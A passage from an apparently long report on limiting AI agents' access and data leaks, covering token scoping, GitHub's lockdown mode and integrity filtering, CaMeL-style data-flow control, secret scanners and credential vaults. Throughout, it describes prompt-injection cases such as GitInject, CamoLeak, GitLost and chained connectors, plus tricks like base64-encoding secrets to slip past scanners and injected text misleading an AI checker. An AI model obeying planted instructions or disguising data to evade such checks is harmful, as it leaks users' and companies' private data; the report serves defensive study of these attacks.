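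When the agents had only written rules about handling data, 57.6% of trials failed, compared with 0.2% when they had the same rules and the full proxy. Most of the failures without the proxy consisted of the model seeing data it shouldn't have, so 57.6% isn't a rate of theft. The agents disclosed an exact value in only 3.7% of trials and completed a forbidden change in 5.5%.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers also added the proxy's controls one layer at a time:

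| Controls in place | Trials with no failure | Requested task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which calls and records are allowed | 46.7% | 75.1% |
| Also removing sensitive fields from records | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Also masking some values and protecting fields from changes | 88.6% | 65.7% |
| Also masking patterns such as passwords in text | 100% | 66.2% |

The first row is closest to what a well-chosen per-task token can do. More than half of those trials still failed, often because a record the agent was allowed to read contained a field it wasn't supposed to see. The other controls helped a good deal, but with them the agent completed fewer of the requested tasks. Some of those tasks were forbidden, so we can't use the drop to estimate how much ordinary work the controls would block.

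The researchers work for a company that sells such a product, and they wrote the policies for tasks chosen so that the policies would usually apply. They found a fault in their imitation services that affected 116 trials in the main comparison, but excluding those trials barely changed the result.

*GitInject* (2026) comes closer to testing real credentials, because its attacks ran on GitHub Actions and tried to extract a workflow's GitHub token. The attacks on a workflow that reviews pull requests planted text in either the pull request's description or `AGENTS.md`, a file that the agent loads as trusted instructions.

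| Model | Successes through `AGENTS.md` | Successes through the description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 resisted the attack in text from the less trusted source, but not the same kind of attack in a file whose instructions it had reason to follow. GPT-5.4 resisted both, though it was tested in only a handful of runs. These counts show whether a token leaked, but they don't measure how much a narrower token would have reduced the damage.

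A task-wide limit can also be too wide for part of the task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) considers coding work shared by several agents, where one runs the tests and another changes the code. If the test-running agent reads planted text in a README or in test output, it may request an action that the fix needs. A task-wide policy allows this because it gives both agents the same permissions. The paper's system, CapScope, sets an overall limit for the task and then gives each agent only part of it. Its test tasks are small Python projects with one bug each, which are much simpler than the work people give a coding assistant.

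### Can software set the limits for open-ended work?

PAuth and Progent both turn a request into limits automatically, and both work best when the request is specific. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, ranks translating goals into enforceable limits among the field's hardest problems. A limit has to be precise enough for software to enforce and simple enough for an ordinary user to check, and the review describes this conflict as unresolved.

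The system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) restricts an agent less when the user's objective is vague. A model reads the objective and the full list of tools, but nothing from the session. It lists the tools the objective plausibly needs, and the system blocks the rest. The model limits an argument only if the objective determines its value, so any value the agent has to look up stays unrestricted.

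This should work well when the user names a repository. If the user instead asks the agent to fix whatever is broken in their projects, without naming any, the limits may allow the agent to read all of them from the start. The system can also be set to allow a call when a rule fails to run, which is convenient but means that a badly written rule protects nothing.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to choose narrower tools and folders for each helper agent. In its case study, about a disputed land boundary, one helper examines satellite images, another checks survey data and a third reads the legal description. The trained model gave each helper less access than the untrained one did, and the helpers still finished the job. One case isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

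*SkillScope* (2026) checks skills (packaged instructions and code that people add to an agent) for actions that go beyond the user's task. It confirmed excessive privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (just under 10%). With added constraints, 88.56% fewer excessive actions ran, and the paper reports that legitimate tasks still worked. But a skill's steps are mostly written in advance, so the permissions it needs are easier to predict than those of an assistant working from a one-sentence request.

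Experiments also tend to fix the right answer beforehand. Xu criticizes benchmarks that measure whether agents choose excess privilege, because the researchers decide which permission is the smallest when they build the test. Some real tasks have no single smallest set of permissions, so a system could score perfectly on such a benchmark and still have to guess what a real user would prefer.

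## What can still leak when the token is no wider than the task?

Even when a token covers exactly what the task needs, an agent that has to read private files and write public comments can still copy those files into the comments. The safeguards against this work outside the token, and each has gaps.

### When the task needs private and public data

Suppose a company publishes its product's manual in a public GitHub repository and keeps the code in a private one. It asks an agent to answer readers' questions about the manual, which often means checking the code. The narrowest token that allows this can read both repositories and comment in the public one. A reader then posts a question asking the agent to paste in the file with the company's pricing rules. If the agent complies, GitHub allows every call, because answering a legitimate question also requires reading the private repository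 and commenting in the public one.

GitHub's lockdown mode hides text written by people without push access from the agent, so it would hide the planted question along with every question from an ordinary reader. GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows therefore lists jobs for which a team may switch the mode off, including spam detection and triage (sorting and labeling new issues). These jobs consist of reading what strangers wrote, so the workflows most exposed to planted text can't use lockdown mode.

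A newer setting, integrity filtering, offers more choice. It gives each item a trust level based on the author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer has accepted the item. The workflow's author sets the minimum level, and GitHub suggests a use for each:

| Minimum level | What the agent sees in a public repository | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| `merged` | Changes that maintainers have merged | Reviewing or changing code |
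| `approved` (the default) | Also content from owners, members and collaborators | Most workflows |
| `unapproved` | Also content from other contributors | Community triage |
| `none` | Everything except content from blocked users | Spam detection, if someone reviews the output |

The `unapproved` level suggested for triage still hides a lot. Someone who uses the software but has never contributed to it has no association with the repository, so their bug report falls below that level. So did the outsider's issue that Classmethod fetched when testing lockdown mode, and its title was about security. To read such reports, a team has to set the level to `none`, which would also let the planted Pacman issue through.

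GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories. The underlying system could prevent them because it also labels private data. An agent cleared to read a private repository carries that repository's label and may write only to places with the same label. The public manual lacks that label, so the rule would stop the pricing file from leaking there. It would also block the honest answers unless someone approved them. According to GitHub Next, the workflows track these labels but don't yet enforce them.

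### Lockdown mode and narrow tokens

Lockdown mode hides text from authors without push access, and it uses the agent's token to check who has that access. The early version queried the repository's list of collaborators, which GitHub shows only to tokens with write or administrator access. *Fix lockdown mode permission check* (kerobbi, 2026) explains that the tokens GitHub issues to Actions jobs and GitHub Apps usually lack that access. For those tokens, GitHub returned an empty list without an error, so the connector treated every author as untrusted and blocked everything.

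A careful team would choose these short-lived tokens, and it would have had to widen its token to make the safeguard usable. According to the Agentic Workflows documentation, teams that turn on lockdown mode should store a separate token, and the example given is a fine-grained personal one. The purpose of the change GitHub announced in June was to avoid stored personal tokens.

The fix, pull request 2361 in the connector's repository, dates from April 2026. It looks up one author at a time through a different part of GitHub's API. kerobbi expected this lookup to work with any valid token, but it failed with the tester's personal token in Classmethod's test. When the lookup fails, the connector still blocks the text, but it now reports the reason in an error.

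Another flaw affected copies of the connector that several people shared over the web with lockdown mode on. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) reports that the connector made everyone's lookups with the credentials of whoever had connected first. If that person's view of a repository differed from a colleague's, the connector could pass an outsider's text to the colleague's model as trusted, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected.

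### A secret stored beside the untrusted text

A support agent has a database role that covers only the support tables, a restriction that would have protected the keys in the Supabase demonstration. Last month, Ben pasted his password into a ticket. Ana now opens a ticket asking the agent to find similar cases and quote them in full. The agent can read Ben's ticket because it needs access to more than one ticket to notice that twenty customers have the same problem, so its reply to Ana could include Ben's password.

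Scanning what the agent sends out can catch some of these leaks. GitHub's hosted connector does this in public repositories. GitHub says the protection is on by default and also covers private repositories whose owners have its Advanced Security product. Users can often bypass a block, which is useful when the scanner mistakes a sample key for a real one, but someone in the habit of clicking through warnings may also let a real key out.

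Such scanners work best on secrets with a recognizable format, as most access tokens have. If Ben's password is his dog's name, a scanner has little to recognize. Kenney and colleagues note that pattern matching can miss unknown credential formats. A hijacked agent could also disguise a secret that the scanner would otherwise catch. *MCP-38* lists encoding as one method, such as rewriting a key in base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits. Another is to combine several harmless facts into a sensitive one, which a scanner that checks one call at a time can't detect.

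The company could instead mask the password before the agent reads the ticket, as Millstone and colleagues' proxy does with sensitive patterns in text. Masking keeps the secret out of the conversation, so it also protects against leaks through other outgoing channels. But it can also miss private details that have no recognizable pattern, such as a dog's name.

### Two connectors that are harmless alone

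Two connectors can leak data together even when each token is as narrow as its job permits. Suppose an employee's assistant has one connector that can read the staff folder but can't write anywhere, and another that reads and answers posts on the company's public forum. Neither allows theft by itself, because the staff folder contains no text from outsiders and the forum contains nothing private. With both attached, an outsider can post a request for the salary list on the forum, and the assistant can publish the list in a reply.

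MCP-38 describes a similar chain, a file reader followed by an email sender, and points out that each operation looks legitimate and only the pattern reveals the theft. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) divides such chains into three steps, bringing in outside text, collecting private data and sending it out, and finds that 27.2% of MCP servers expose at least one tool an attacker could use in them. Development tools stand out for collecting data because they read logs and configuration files, while email and messaging servers stand out for sending it. Most of these are ordinary features that the connectors need, such as sending email, so weeding out faulty connectors won't solve the problem.

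*Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes a malicious weather connector. It can't query the user's banking connector directly, but it can instruct the model to do so, and users have no easy way to set boundaries between connectors. The paper says that each added server expands the attack surface exponentially. Even counting only pairs, ten connectors make 45 combinations, and an eleventh adds ten more.

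The services behind the connectors can't check these combinations because each receives only the calls made to it, so the check has to happen where the data from all the connectors comes together.

### CaMeL and data-flow control

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, does this by preventing any model that sees untrusted text from choosing the actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a summary or an email address. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the calls. For the developer who asked Cursor about the latest support ticket, a simplified plan might be:

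```
ticket = read_latest_ticket()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this ticket", ticket)
show_to_developer(summary)
```

No line of the program reads the table of keys, and the planted message can't add one because the program is complete before the software fetches the ticket.

Planted text can still change the values in the program. Nikolaou and colleagues give a plan that finds Bob's email address in a set of messages and then writes to him. Someone who can add a message to that set could supply a different address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A policy checks the tags before each call and can block a message to an address that came from untrusted text. In the forum example, the salary list would carry a tag that lets only staff read it, so the software would block posting it on the forum.

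Plans alone, without the tags, are weaker than they look. Dongol proves that a fixed plan can leak private notes if the quarantined model reads both the notes and a hostile email before writing a reply, because the plan then sends whatever the model wrote. With CaMeL-style tags, the software refuses to send it. Even then, two details matter:

- An attacker who can see the refused requests, including their contents, can learn about the notes from them. Showing only which tool the software refused is harmless.
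- The tags have to follow decisions as well as data. If a plan sends a message only when the notes mention a merger, the message gives away the merger without quoting a word of the notes.

Some damage doesn't involve a forbidden flow. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider an assistant that sends the user's schedule to their boss. If the assistant's plan is fixed, a planted calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

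Someone also has to write a policy for each kind of call. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the call it covers, so a long plan may fail at its last step. Their extension checks the whole plan in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of the language make it hard to guarantee where information flows.

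### An outgoing channel that needs no token

In October 2025, the researcher Omer Mayraz disclosed CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) explains that the attacker hid instructions in a pull request, where Copilot could read them but people viewing the page could not. When a developer asked Copilot about the pull request, it searched for code and keys in the private repositories that the developer could open.

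GitHub's pages normally block requests to outside domains, which should have kept the data from leaving. The attack got around this with Camo, GitHub's own service for displaying outside images safely. A token's scope doesn't control whether a page loads an image, so no scope could have closed this channel. A narrower token would have limited what Copilot could read, but a developer who wants help with private code has to let Copilot read that code.

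GitHub fixed the flaw by no longer showing images in Copilot Chat, according to VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*. GitLab had made a similar change to Duo. This stops leaks through images, but data can still leak if the user clicks a link that contains it. Every chat application also has to make the change itself, because a connector can't control how the application displays an answer.

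Agentic Workflows have no chat window, and GitHub restricts what they can send out. In GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the company describes running the agent in a container behind a firewall that allows only listed destinations. The agent reads GitHub through a read-only connector and can't write to it directly. Its proposed changes go through these steps:

1. The agent submits each change to a separate connector that only stores it.
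2. After the agent has finished, software discards any kind of change that the workflow's author didn't declare in advance, and enforces limits such as three pull requests per run.
3. The software moderates the text and removes secrets and, where configured, web addresses.
4. An AI model looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious code. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that a positive finding stops the changes, and so does a failure of the check itself.
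5. A separate job with write permission makes the remaining changes.

This should stop an agent from sending data to an unlisted server or opening a hundred pull requests, but data can still leak through the declared outputs. In GitLost, a single permitted comment was enough to leak the private README. The filters remove web addresses and passwords, which a README may not contain.

Only the AI check might catch an answer that quotes the wrong repository. It can compare the output with the workflow's purpose, but none of the three threats it reports covers private text other than credentials. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misled the agent may mislead the check too. A team can choose a different engine or add its own scanners.

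### When strangers' text determines the task

If a user asks an agent to fix whatever the open issues describe, nobody can work out the right token scope without reading the issues. One may concern a spelling mistake in the manual and another the payment code. An issue planted by an attacker then becomes part of the task description.

Designs like CaMeL don't handle such requests well, because the planner has to write the program before the issues are read and so doesn't know what to fix. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call it a fundamental limitation that untrusted data may specify the required actions.

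A planner can partly get around this by preparing for many possibilities. Foerster and colleagues tried it with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner wrote programs with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for tasks in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Planted text couldn't add new actions, but it could push the agent into an unsuitable branch. For example, if the plan allowed for closing cookie notices, the agent might click on an advertisement disguised as one. Computer tasks have recurring obstacles to plan for, whereas a bug report can contain almost any request.

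Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In one of their designs, a separate model reads each document and can return only a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no. This would suit triage, where a model could read one issue and pick a label from a fixed list. A planted issue could then cause only a wrong label on itself. The design doesn't suit fixing bugs, because a code change can't come from a fixed list.

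When an agent fixes bugs, a person can decide which issues it sees. In Agentic Workflows, a maintainer can endorse a stranger's issue by adding a label the workflow recognizes, or a thumbs-up if the team has enabled that feature. The agent then treats the issue as if a trusted colleague had written it.

This works only if the maintainer sees all the text the model receives. A bug report could contain a hidden paragraph, as the CamoLeak pull request did, and the maintainer would endorse it without seeing it. GitHub's removal of hidden text is therefore more useful here than it would have been against the Pacman issue, which was in plain view.

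A hurried maintainer may still endorse a visible request as friendly as the one in the Pacman repository. The endorsement also covers only whether the agent should read the issue, so the maintainer still has to choose separately which repositories the fix may touch.

### Keeping the credential outside the agent

None of these leaks exposes the token itself. Agents did obtain tokens in the Comment and Control findings, but other safeguards prevent that.

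In Kenney and colleagues' vault, the agent's code names a connector, and the vault adds the credential to the request outside the code's environment. The 16 probes came from two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, a source of economic data. They checked 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations for the credentials. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back what they receive, and called OpenAI's API, which returned a message that the request had no credential.

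None of these searches found a credential, and the successful call to GitHub showed that the sandbox wasn't cut off from the network. The FRED connector failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED expected it in the web address. The key didn't leak, but a fault like this can lead a busy developer to paste the key into the code. The researchers didn't test redirects or a registered service that an attacker had taken over.

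GitHub uses a similar design in Agentic Workflows. A gateway in a separate container holds the connectors' tokens, and a proxy holds the keys for the AI model. The agent's container has access to much of the machine's file system, because coding agents need compilers and scripts, but GitHub covers selected folders with empty ones.

Neither design would stop the leaks described above, because none of them requires the agent to see a token. Kenney and colleagues lowered their risk score for indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12, and they call the vault necessary but not sufficient. Their agent's code also wrote its own requests, so a hijacked agent might be able to send GitHub any request the token allows. GitHub's workflows are stricter because the agent has to use the read-only connector, which makes the limits on its tools much harder to bypass.

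### Is scoping secondary?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CaMeL, treat least privilege as good practice for every agent, but they base their defenses on separating untrusted text from the power to act. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. The leaks in this section support their view, because each happens even with a correctly scoped token.

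Others argue that once an agent is following an attacker's instructions, only its permissions limit what it can do. Levi comes close to this view in *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, describing the agent as "a credentialed actor" with read access to repositories that the attacker can't open. By this reasoning, the agent's access is the main problem, and the planted text is just a way to exploit it.

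Like token scoping, the firewall and the limits on declared outputs still apply after a hijack, because they run outside the model, where planted text can't change their rules. But each of them covers only particular routes. The firewall doesn't inspect the comment that GitHub posts after the agent has finished, and the secret scanner doesn't flag a salary. When a service refuses to return a file, the agent can't leak that file by any route, including ones nobody has thought of. That is a strong reason to narrow the token first, though narrowing it doesn't protect data that the task requires.

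Which approach should come first also depends on which ones people can use. A team that builds a triage workflow can have one model read each issue and return only a label, which costs little and protects against theft better than a narrow token with an open comment box. People who use Cursor or Claude Desktop can't separate the text this way because these applications put everything into one conversation. But they can already choose a narrower token and disconnect the connectors a task doesn't need.

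A team that adopts a system like CaMeL still has a reason to narrow its tokens, because a mistake in writing the policies or tagging the data can let private data through. If the software wrongly treats one table as public, a role confined to the support tables exposes customers' messages at worst, while an administrator's role could expose the company's keys as well.
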